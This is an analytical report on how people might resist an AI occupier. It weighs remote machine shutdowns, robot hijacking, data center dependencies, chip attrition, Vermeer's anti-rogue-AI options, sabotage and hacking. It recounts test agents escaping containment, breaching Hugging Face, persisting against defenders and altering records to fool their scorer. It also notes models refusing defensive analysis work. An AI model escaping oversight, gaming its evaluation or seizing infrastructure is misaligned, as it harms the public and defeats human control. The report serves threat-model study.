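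Disabling machines remotely can also hurt the AI that does it. A dependent AI needs tractors to feed its workers and vans to carry its repair crews, which may run the same software as everybody else's. Its own updates could also go wrong. In July 2025, a software failure at SpaceX cut off Starlink users around the world for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units lost their connections along the whole front. An AI that managed every truck through one system could halt its own deliveries through a similar failure, or lose all the trucks to a rival AI that took over the system.

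Locking machines also shows people that the occupier can disable them remotely. Owners who saw their neighbors' trucks stop would have good reason to remove the antennas from their own, and the occupier would then lose those trucks' location data too. A self-sufficient AI could ignore most of these drawbacks, since it would not need the people or their trucks.

### Robots that an update could turn

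Unlike a hijacked truck, a hijacked robot with hands could do much of what a person can. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) are most concerned about robots that can move around, handle objects skillfully, and run advanced AI on their own computers. They warn that such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from a "robot insurgency", in which a hostile state or misaligned AI turns them against the people around them. The robots would already be inside homes and workplaces. If they had also taken over repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore what they destroyed.

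This is a forecast, and the evidence so far comes from small tests. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) describes a demonstration in Shanghai in which security researchers took control of a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot struck a mannequin on the head, and the attack spread to nearby robots. The Body Problem's *Designed In* reports that researchers had earlier found a preinstalled remote-access service in Unitree's robot dogs, with about 1,900 devices exposed. Neither finding shows that one attacker could seize millions of robots from many manufacturers. But an AI occupier that already controlled those manufacturers would not need to hack the robots. Household robots might then supply some of the 164 million guards that the old counterinsurgency ratio implies.

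Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots should accept updates only while plugged into an authorized charging station, and should receive radio signals only from authorized controllers. Robots would also carry receivers that can make them keep away from certain places or shut down safely. They also recommend leaving out any ability a robot doesn't need, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. They concede that few, if any, of the broader restrictions would be free of economic cost, since the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful.

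Most of these measures would work better before a takeover than after one. Wired updates would slow down a hijacking, but perhaps only by a day if robots charged every night and the occupier controlled the charging stations. The occupier could also use the shutdown signal against people's robots and change the software on its own robots to ignore the signal. Physical limits would last longer, because a software update can't add hardware, such as hands on a vacuum cleaner.

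### Tools that need no permission

People would still have many machines that no manufacturer can access remotely. The average American car is nearly 13 years old, and many older cars either never had a cellular connection or lost it when phone companies closed their 3G networks. These cars would still need fuel, and filling stations need electricity to pump it. A small number of large refineries produce most of the fuel, and gasoline stored in an ordinary can may deteriorate within months.

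Suppose a village has 1,000 liters of diesel and an old tractor, and growing grain takes 100 liters per hectare over a season. The village can farm 10 hectares. At 3 tonnes per hectare and 250 kilograms of grain per person, the harvest feeds

10 × 3,000/250 = 120 people

for a year, before losses and seed for the next crop. The diesel is then gone. Some old engines can run on vegetable oil, and a hectare of rapeseed might yield about 1,000 liters, so the village could in principle set aside a tenth of its land for fuel. But yields would fall without manufactured fertilizer, and the tractor would still need filters, belts and tires. People could take parts from scrapped tractors for some years, though rubber ages even when nobody uses it.

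Hand tools need no fuel, but they are slow. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and an engine can turn perhaps 3 of those into useful work. A person working at a steady 75 watts would need 40 hours to do the same amount. Replacing the village's 1,000 liters with hand labor would take 40,000 hours, which is a year's full-time work for 20 people and would leave them little time for resistance.

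The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that civilians owned about 857 million firearms in 2017, nearly half of them in the United States. Nobody can switch off an ordinary rifle remotely, but it needs ammunition, most of which comes from factories. Rifles would also do little against armored machines or high-flying drones.

Handheld radios work without a network over a few kilometers, as long as people can charge the batteries. An occupier that is listening can detect each transmission and use it to help locate the sender. Receiving is much safer, but somebody else has to take the risk of transmitting.

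### Offline machines, repair rights and manual controls

Running machines offline protects them against new commands. Ruter, for example, could cut off its Yutong bus by removing the SIM card. But going offline does not remove code already in the machine. Dragon Sector told Railway Technology that nobody could update the Impuls trains' software remotely, yet the trains still stopped. An AI that wrote software for years while pretending to serve people could leave similar code in millions of machines, set to disable them on a certain date or when they lose a signal.

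Repair rights would make such code easier to find. John Deere's license forbids owners and independent mechanics from modifying its software, and some American farmers use pirated Ukrainian versions to get around this, according to DW. Newag has offered railways a free license for the Impuls control software. According to Rollingstock World's *Newag to make control system licence for Impuls trains open source*, this would let them restore the version installed when they bought the trains. That would help only if the original version had no locks.

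An AI occupier could ignore a legal right to repair, so people would need to obtain manuals and copies of the software, and practice repairs, beforehand. Even Dragon Sector's skilled members struggled without this preparation. Their experiments disabled one spare train computer, and another burned out. The group also left one train unrepaired because its lock was in the program itself, and changing that would have required new safety approval. People under occupation could skip the approval, at some risk to passengers.

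Manual controls, such as a hand-operated valve or a mechanical ignition switch, would work regardless of who controlled the software. They cost money to install and test, and staff who never use them forget how. People also have to be able to reach them, which an occupier could prevent by fencing off a pumping station, for example. They seem most useful for small, scattered equipment such as village wells and farm generators, which would take many machines to guard.

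Governments have also tried excluding foreign manufacturers. In December 2025, the American communications regulator blocked new authorizations for foreign-made drones. The infrastructure think tank Aii argues that a robot's design and risks depend on what it does, not on who built it. Excluding foreign suppliers may protect a country from foreign governments, but it would not protect against an AI that had taken over domestic suppliers.

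### Shutdowns missing from the record

A deliberate shutdown can go unnoticed if it looks like an ordinary breakdown. The train with the false compressor fault would probably have been recorded as a mechanical failure if SPS hadn't hired Dragon Sector. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about locks and failed updates, and journalists are unlikely to hear about a mechanic who bypasses a lock in an afternoon. Locks may therefore be both more common and easier to defeat than the known cases suggest.

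The lack of a large deliberate shutdown is also only weak evidence that nobody could cause one. Someone with hidden access to a million vehicles would gain little by stopping ten of them, because the owners would investigate and might close off the access. An AI preparing a takeover would have the same reason to wait.

Recovery would probably take longer under an occupation than it did in these cases. In most of them, only one supplier's machines failed, and Viasat could ship new modems because trucks, warehouses and telephones still worked. If an AI occupier disabled all of these in the same hour, mechanics might be unable to reach the trucks, and nobody could open the warehouses where the spare parts were stored.

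## What AI systems need to keep running

An AI occupier would have to keep its own machines running. Its software runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and network connections, and people or robots have to repair all this equipment. The AI could keep running for years without new chips, but only for minutes without cooling.

| What the AI needs | How concentrated the supply is | How long an AI could last without it | What people do in 2026 |
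|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Many thousands of power plants, though the largest sites each use as much as a city | Minutes on batteries, then perhaps a few days on diesel | Run and repair plants and lines |
| Cooling | Separate equipment at each site | Minutes | Clean and repair it |
| New chips | One company makes most of the advanced ones | Years | Make them, with scarce skills |
| Networks | Over a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables | A single site could run alone, but its copies would lose contact with others | Mend cables and replace equipment |
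| Repair work | Spread across the whole economy | Until something essential breaks | Nearly all of it |

### Electricity and cooling

In November 2026, the AI data center with the largest power capacity is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with about 946 for Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and about 824 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The data center figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80 percent of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

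Cooling and other overhead add roughly 20 percent at a site like New Carlisle, which brings the total to about 1,244 megawatts. Batteries usually carry a data center for a few minutes while diesel generators start. If generators had to supply this whole load, and produced 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, they would burn

1,244,000 × 24/4 ≈ 7.5 million liters

a day, or about 230 tanker trucks of diesel. A site could store enough for a few days, but hardly for a few months. Some large sites generate their own electricity from natural gas, so they depend less on the grid but more on a pipeline.

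Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. When cooling stops, densely packed chips reach their temperature limit within minutes and slow down or switch off. This usually prevents damage, so they can start again once cooling returns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that even midday heat made the speed of Meta's training run vary by 1 to 2 percent over the day.

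No single site holds much of the world's AI computing power. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. In March 2026, the largest site was New Carlisle, with the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s, or 3 percent of that total. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers at once, as Vox points out, so losing one site would not shut them down.

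### Chips and networks

By most estimates, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips use. A supply this concentrated is easy to interrupt, but a few factories are easier to guard than a continent's power lines. A chip takes months to pass through a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. The largest data centers, by contrast, go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

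Network equipment fails less often than AI chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where about 0.05 percent of the switches connecting servers have a serious error or crash each month, or about 0.6 percent a year. Undersea cables break more often, some 150 to 200 times in a normal year, and repair ships mend them while other cables carry the traffic.

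### Half the chips in seven years

Suppose an AI occupier can't get new chips, and 9 percent of those it has fail permanently each year. After t years, it has 0.91^t of its original stock, and half the chips are gone when

t = ln 0.5/ln 0.91 ≈ 7.3 years.

The 9 percent is a rough figure from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, unexpected problems interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, and GPU issues caused 58.7 percent of these interruptions, or about 246. That rate would produce about 1,660 GPU issues in a year, equal to 10 percent of the number of GPUs. Counting only faults in the GPUs themselves and their memory gives about 8 percent.

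Many of these GPUs were probably still usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper about recovering from such failures, cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73 percent of failures. But *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI systems, and many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer.

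| Assumption | Permanent losses | Half the chips are gone after |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting solves 73 percent of failures | 2.4 percent a year | 28 years |
| Restarting solves 22.7 percent of failures | 7 percent a year | 9.6 years |
| Every failure is permanent | 9 percent a year | 7.3 years |
| IBM's lower rate, with no repairs | 2 percent a month | 2.9 years |
| IBM's higher rate, with no repairs | 5 percent a month | 1.1 years |

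The first two rows are only illustrations, because the restart figures cover all kinds of failure, including software errors. The last two probably overstate the AI's losses, since a server with a broken fan can still supply parts for other servers. None of these rates comes from tracking chips into old age, when more of them may fail. An AI short of chips could run them more slowly and keep them cooler than a company would.

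Gradual hardware losses would disrupt the training of new models before they stopped existing models from working. Thousands of GPUs have to work in step to train a large model, so one failure can halt them all. After training, a copy of the model can run on a handful of GPUs, and a failure stops only that copy.

### Slow and fast shortages

An embargo on new chips would mainly limit an AI occupier's growth. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that growth would end once the chips already in the supply chain ran out. But the AI would still have its existing chips. If it lost 9 percent of them each year while better software let each remaining chip do 10 percent more work, total output would hardly change (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1). Planned Obsolescence suggests that AI systems might at first multiply without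 new hardware by distilling themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips.

Losing power stops AI systems much faster than losing the supply of new chips, because large data centers can store so little energy. They shut down when their batteries and fuel run out, but their chips are mostly undamaged and can resume work when the power returns. People who cut the power would therefore have to keep it off, whereas burned-out chips stay useless even if those people later lose control of the chip factories.

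### Ukraine's grid and the Gulf data centers

In October 2022, Russia began sustained missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's electricity system. On November 23, strikes left much of the country without power and disconnected all of its working nuclear plants from the grid. Engineers reconnected the plants within a few days, and by April 2023 Ukraine was exporting electricity again. But attacks in the spring of 2024 disabled about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what the country needs at its winter peak, and rolling blackouts followed that summer. Further attacks caused long outages in the freezing weather of early 2026.

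Crews can often restore supply in hours or days by routing electricity around the damage, but rebuilding a power station may take years. Ukraine also had air defenses, electricity imports and equipment donated by other countries. A worldwide AI occupier would have no foreign donors, though it could move equipment from any region it controlled.

Even a large fall in generation might not leave an AI short of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If the AI could send electricity wherever it liked, it could lose half the supply and still run every data center by cutting off other users. Real grids are less flexible, so damage close to a site can still shut it down when electricity is plentiful elsewhere.

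In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. It expected a long recovery and advised customers to move their work to other regions. An AI with copies in several regions could also move its work, much faster than a building can be repaired, if the other sites had spare computing capacity.

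### The people AI still needs

Software has taken over much of the work of dealing with failures. Meta had to restart training of OPT-175B, a model it released in 2022, more than 105 times, or about every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. A survey that *ReviveMoE* cites found that dealing with failures took 56 percent of the training time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that spends 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. Automatic systems isolate misbehaving GPUs and restart the job, but technicians still have to replace the broken hardware.

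Those technicians are a tiny part of the workforce behind AI. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. The figure is untested, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and count how many people could disappear without affecting it.

Lee thinks that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories and that people remain partly because equipment breaks down. If so, factories that look almost fully automated could still stop soon after the repair staff left. The need for repairs would also explain why the last few percent of jobs may take the longest to automate.

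### Forecasts of self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI systems might be able to sustain themselves without people within five years, and more likely than not will be able to within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about why today's humanoid robots aren't more useful. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, but Cotra suspects they mainly lack good enough software. If she is right, better AI could make the existing robots useful, and companies would have strong reasons to automate the chip factories that limit their growth. Planned Obsolescence predicts that regulations and old habits would delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple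 of years.

Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. He also doubts that a working prototype would spread quickly. Six years before the conversation, he wrote about Starship's small delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Once a humanoid has all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones.

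If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Whether 10 million would be enough to keep AI systems running depends on how much each robot can do and how long it lasts.

Breakdowns could cancel out much of that growth. Suppose a robot fails after every seven days of work, and another robot needs one day to repair it. At any time, a quarter of the robots are either broken or repairing others. If repairs take three days, that share rises to 60 percent. If they take seven days, the robots can do nothing except repair each other, however many there are. This calculation gives some support to Lee's main doubt about extrapolating production, which is that robots may be too hard to repair.

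Cotra also considers whether very capable AI systems might avoid the need for ordinary robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee grants that enough clever AI would probably find something, but thinks it might take decades. Neither has much evidence about how fast this could happen.

Another argument is that a small AI population could keep running on far less than a modern economy. One capable AI with a chip, a solar panel and two remotely operated robots could scavenge parts from abandoned buildings and slowly build up from there. A power grid failure wouldn't stop it, because it would run on solar power. This may be a plausible way for an AI to outlive people, but an AI occupier reduced to this state would already have lost control, since two robots could not hold a society against its will.

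All the dates in this debate, and any estimate of when a strike would stop hurting an AI, rest on guesses about robotics or about technology that doesn't exist yet. Cotra's figure of tens of millions is a guess about today's economy. The figures for electricity and chip failures have better evidence behind them, although they come from data centers that people maintain.

### Vermeer's three options

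Governments might have stronger weapons against an AI than a resistance movement would. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He assumed an AI that was an imminent, catastrophic threat and could survive without human maintainers, which makes it close to a self-sufficient AI. He told Vox that people discussing such threats "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

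Exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics by inducing high voltages in wires. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but the pulse exceeds 75 percent of its peak strength over only about 100,000. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land. Covering a tenth of it strongly would therefore take

15,000,000/100,000 = 150 detonations.

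Vermeer stresses that nobody can know how much equipment this would destroy without doing it. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large data centers may be similarly shielded. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

People might try to shut down the internet to stop an AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The American government could try to make the main network companies stop routing traffic, but many of them are probably outside the United States. It might more easily shut down the central servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organizations run most of them. But stored copies of the records would keep many connections working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses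 directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean cutting off more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links, which Vermeer considers impossible to do quickly enough to help. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to defeat it without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to send other AI tools against the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needed. The other would hunt down the AI's copies and delete them. He thinks these tools are more promising than the other options but highly speculative. A hunter with enough freedom to beat the AI might also escape human control, while a tightly restricted one might lose. Before a takeover, people could run a hunter on whole data centers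 while the rogue AI had only the computers it could find. After a takeover, the AI would have the data centers and the advantage they provide.

Vermeer judges an electromagnetic pulse by whether it would harm the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it would harm people's efforts to survive and respond. Suppose a pulse left the AI with half its former capability and people with a fifth of theirs. The AI would then be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as strong relative to people as before. Shielded robots or stored backups could easily produce this result. The same test seems useful for an internet shutdown or any other attack on something both sides need.

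Vermeer left out strikes on power and computing infrastructure because a first look suggested they would be hard to carry out on a global scale. He also set aside local measures such as cutting power to a data center, although he thinks cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse if authorities can identify the sites and still control the power company. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments should plan together beforehand and put prevention first.

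### Sabotage in the three reference cases

A resistance movement would have neither nuclear weapons nor network companies, so its members would have to rely on simple damage to equipment. How much capacity that could keep out of service depends on how fast the AI occupier makes repairs. If saboteurs disable a fraction d of the working equipment each month, and each repair takes r months, the share out of service settles at

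dr/(1 + dr).

If saboteurs disable 2 percent of the working equipment each month and repairs take a month, only about 2 percent is out of service at any time. To keep half of it out, the share disabled each month multiplied by the repair time in months must equal 1. If repairs take six months, saboteurs would have to disable a sixth of the working equipment every month. Russia did damage on that scale in Ukraine only with large numbers of missiles and drones. A movement with simple tools would probably do far less damage across a whole country, let alone the world.

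A dependent AI is the most exposed because people do its repairs. If the crews refused to work, the repair time r would grow, and the same amount of sabotage would keep much more equipment out of service. Sabotage might then deny the AI a region for some time, though mostly because of the refusal. The people who keep electricity flowing to the data centers would also have to refuse, since an occupier would cut power to homes before data centers. Without the crews' refusal, sabotage would be unlikely to deny a dependent AI its overall supply.

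A partly automated AI with robots that could mend power lines and replace servers would be able to repair damage quickly. Sabotage would hurt it mainly by using up parts that it still needed people to make. If damage raised its permanent chip losses from 9 to 15 percent a year, and it could get no new chips, it would lose half of them in 4.3 years instead of 7.3. The AI could still use those four years to automate the remaining jobs. It would probably run short of chips first on Lee's forecast, but might well finish in time on Cotra's.

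If a self-sufficient AI's industry doubled every year, destroying a tenth of it would set the AI back about eight weeks. People would have to destroy half of its industry every year just to stop it from growing.

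## Human hackers against AI-defended networks

A hacker who finds a flaw in widely used software may be able to reach thousands of machines at once, while saboteurs have to reach each machine they damage. A resistance movement might use such flaws to spy on an AI occupier, disrupt its deliveries, or take back a power company's control system. These aims differ in difficulty. One flaw may be enough to break in, but disruption requires access to the right machine for long enough to do damage. People retaking a network would have to get in and then keep out an opponent that knew the network better than they did.

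### When defenders run out of flaws

An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, the attacker tends to benefit if both are spending little and the defender if both are spending a lot.

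In a simple model, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share q of them. Attackers can use the flaws they found and the defenders missed, an average of 100 × q(1 − q).

| Share each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know | Chance they know at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | Almost certain |
| 50 percent | 25 | Almost certain |
| 90 percent | 9 | Almost certain |
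| 99 percent | 1 | 63 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 10 percent |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the attackers benefit until each side finds half of them. After that, more effort helps the defenders, but they aren't safe until they find nearly all the flaws.

An AI occupier would find a larger share of the flaws than people would. If people found 10 percent and the AI found 99 percent, people would have about a 10 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in any one program. Across 200 such programs, they could expect to have a way into about 19, so they would be much more likely to get in somewhere than to get into a particular power station. Their real chances might be lower, because the flaws people find are probably the easy ones that the AI has found too. They might be higher if every copy of the AI overlooked the same kind of flaw.

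The speed of repair also matters, because updates keep adding flaws. If a program gains 50 new flaws a year and each stays open for 60 days, about eight are open at any time. If the AI closes each one within two hours, the average number open falls to about 0.01. The AI could also repair every copy of a program soon after noticing an attack, so hackers might be able to use each flaw only once.

The model assumes that the defender tries hard everywhere. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps companies only if they invest in defense. An AI occupier might likewise neglect old equipment it considered unimportant. The result also doesn't hold for every technology. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and some, such as missiles,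 probably favor the attacker even at a large scale.

### Tests of attack and repair

Most tests of AI hacking skill measure attack rather than defense. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

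In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 earlier, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, that improvement could be luck. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend.

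These simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Human hackers facing an AI occupier would face active defenders and consequences for setting off alarms. If a defender had a 5 percent chance of noticing each of 32 steps, an attacker would finish unnoticed about 19 percent of the time. If the chance were 20 percent, the attacker would finish unnoticed less than once in a thousand attempts.

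Skill at attack is only indirect evidence about defense. Both begin with finding flaws, but a defender must also repair them without breaking anything. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, where competing teams' AI systems tried to find and repair flaws the organizers had planted in widely used software. In the August 2025 final, the systems together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, and they also found 18 real ones. Repairs took about 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. Human security teams can rarely work that quickly or cheaply, but an attacker who knew of one of the 27 planted flaws left open could still have used it.

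Repairs are harder when the software has to keep running. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had AI agents attack and defend machines in 23 contests. The defenders repaired flaws 54 percent of the time, while the attackers got in 28 percent of the time. But the defenders' success rate fell to 24 percent when the service also had to stay available, and to 15 percent when they also had to keep out every intruder. Under these conditions, they had no significant advantage over the attackers. An AI occupier would face this difficulty in a power station or water plant that it couldn't stop for repairs.

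The nearest thing to people attacking an AI-defended network was a 2016 contest at the DEF CON hacking conference. Mayhem, the winner of an earlier DARPA competition for automated systems, played against 14 human teams. Each competitor had to protect its own programs while attacking everyone else's, and Mayhem finished last. That result is weak evidence about current AI. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, entered AI systems in a hacking competition against human teams, and the best of them finished in the top 5 percent. But those systems only solved attack puzzles and didn't have to defend anything. No published contest has pitted skilled human teams against a network defended by one of the strongest AI models of 2026.

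### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, people had to defend against an attack by AI agents. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents running on them escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

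OpenAI had several chances to stop them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not understand its significance. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes what followed.

| Date | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
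| June 27 | An alert led OpenAI staff to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI took the compromised service offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cut the agents' network access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
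| July 19 | An alert about different activity led OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |

OpenAI therefore discovered what the agents had done 12 days after they returned to the internet, and Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by then. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI tool that sorts security alerts with detecting it. But several of the company's systems had produced warnings that nobody connected in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents spent about two and a half days inside and rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed a route, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

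Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, according to Hugging Face's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of the actions failed, but the agents could continue after thousands of failures because the defenders were slow to connect the warnings. Human hackers who failed so often against an AI defender would probably be caught on the first day.

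The defenders needed AI to make sense of so many actions. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because of their safety restrictions. Hugging Face then used its own computers to run GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Hugging Face says this let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and it now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. The advice would matter even more under an AI occupier, which could deny people access to any model it hosted or make the model give them false answers.

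People stopped the agents largely because people still controlled the equipment. Hugging Face could disconnect the agents, and OpenAI could shut down the models they ran on. Cleanup still took a long time. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Meanwhile, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI had to completely rebuild the compromised cluster of machines. On July 29, it found and shut down another version of the main model, after believing it had already shut down the whole family.

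People who retook a network from an AI occupier would face the same work without a trusted starting point. The AI could have spent years planting backdoors, some of which might be in the software people used to rebuild. People might need only one flaw to break in, but they would then have to find every flaw the AI could use to return.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in this incident were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents were not trying to take over anything, and they altered records of their own actions mostly to fool the scorer. A system that was hiding from human investigators might have gone unnoticed for much longer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that might also be the last.

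The agents also coordinated poorly at times. According to OpenAI, they got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, and did not always distrust goals that other agents gave them. If an AI occupier's copies were equally trusting, people who learned to imitate their messages might be able to mislead them. The occupier could guard against this by making its copies verify each message, and it would have good reason to do so after the first deception.

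### Physical access, insiders and friendly AI

Someone standing beside a machine can do things that a remote hacker can't, such as disconnecting it. An AI that relied on people for repairs would have to let crews near its equipment, although it could watch them and design the equipment to reject unauthorized changes. A self-sufficient AI could keep people out of its buildings. Unplugging a machine would stop the AI from using it, but people would still need working software and credentials to run it themselves.

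Disconnecting a system from outside networks helps protect whoever controls it. If people held a pumping station with no network connection, the AI occupier couldn't take it over remotely, but it could isolate its own control systems in the same way. Isolation can still fail. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It probably got in on portable drives.

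Insiders have often made hacking unnecessary, since a technician with a password can log in. An AI occupier could limit each technician's access and require two people to approve any important change, but it would still have to trust someone in an emergency if its own systems failed. Insiders would have fewer opportunities as robots took over the work, and none once the AI was self-sufficient.

A friendly AI would help most by raising the share of flaws that people could find. In the earlier model, people found 10 percent of a program's flaws and the defender found 99 percent, so people had about a 10 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw. If a friendly AI raised their share to 60 percent, that chance would rise to 45 percent. But if the defender then found 99.9 percent of the flaws, the chance would fall to about 6 percent. Even a fairly good friendly AI might therefore achieve little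 against a much better one.

People would also need chips and electricity to run their AI where the occupier couldn't reach it, and some reason to trust it. A model they downloaded before the takeover would be out of date but perhaps safer, since the occupier couldn't update it. It might still be unsafe if misaligned AI systems had helped train it.

### Hardening before a takeover

Some researchers want to make society so secure that an AI could not seize its infrastructure. RAND's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* hypothesizes that practical safeguards could hold even against a superintelligence. Its suggestions include isolated networks, rooms shielded from radio signals, limits on how much data can pass, encryption, and rules that require several people to act together. Unlike aligning one company's models, such defenses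 would work against any hostile AI, including one that a criminal had deliberately released.

The main objection is that ordinary people have already defeated many of these safeguards, often by deceiving someone with access. Requiring several people makes this harder. If an AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading any one guard, and five guards must all agree, its chance of success is

0.2^5 ≈ 0.03 percent.

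But if it could try this at 1,000 separate sites, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 27 percent. The guards' decisions also might not be independent, because a convincing forged order could fool all five.

Hardening would also take years, and many governments and companies would have to pay for it before they were sure the threat was real. It might do nothing against an AI that invented a new weapon. Buterin's hopes for computer security depend on AI that finds bugs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such tools also help attackers. Developers gain from them only if they fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

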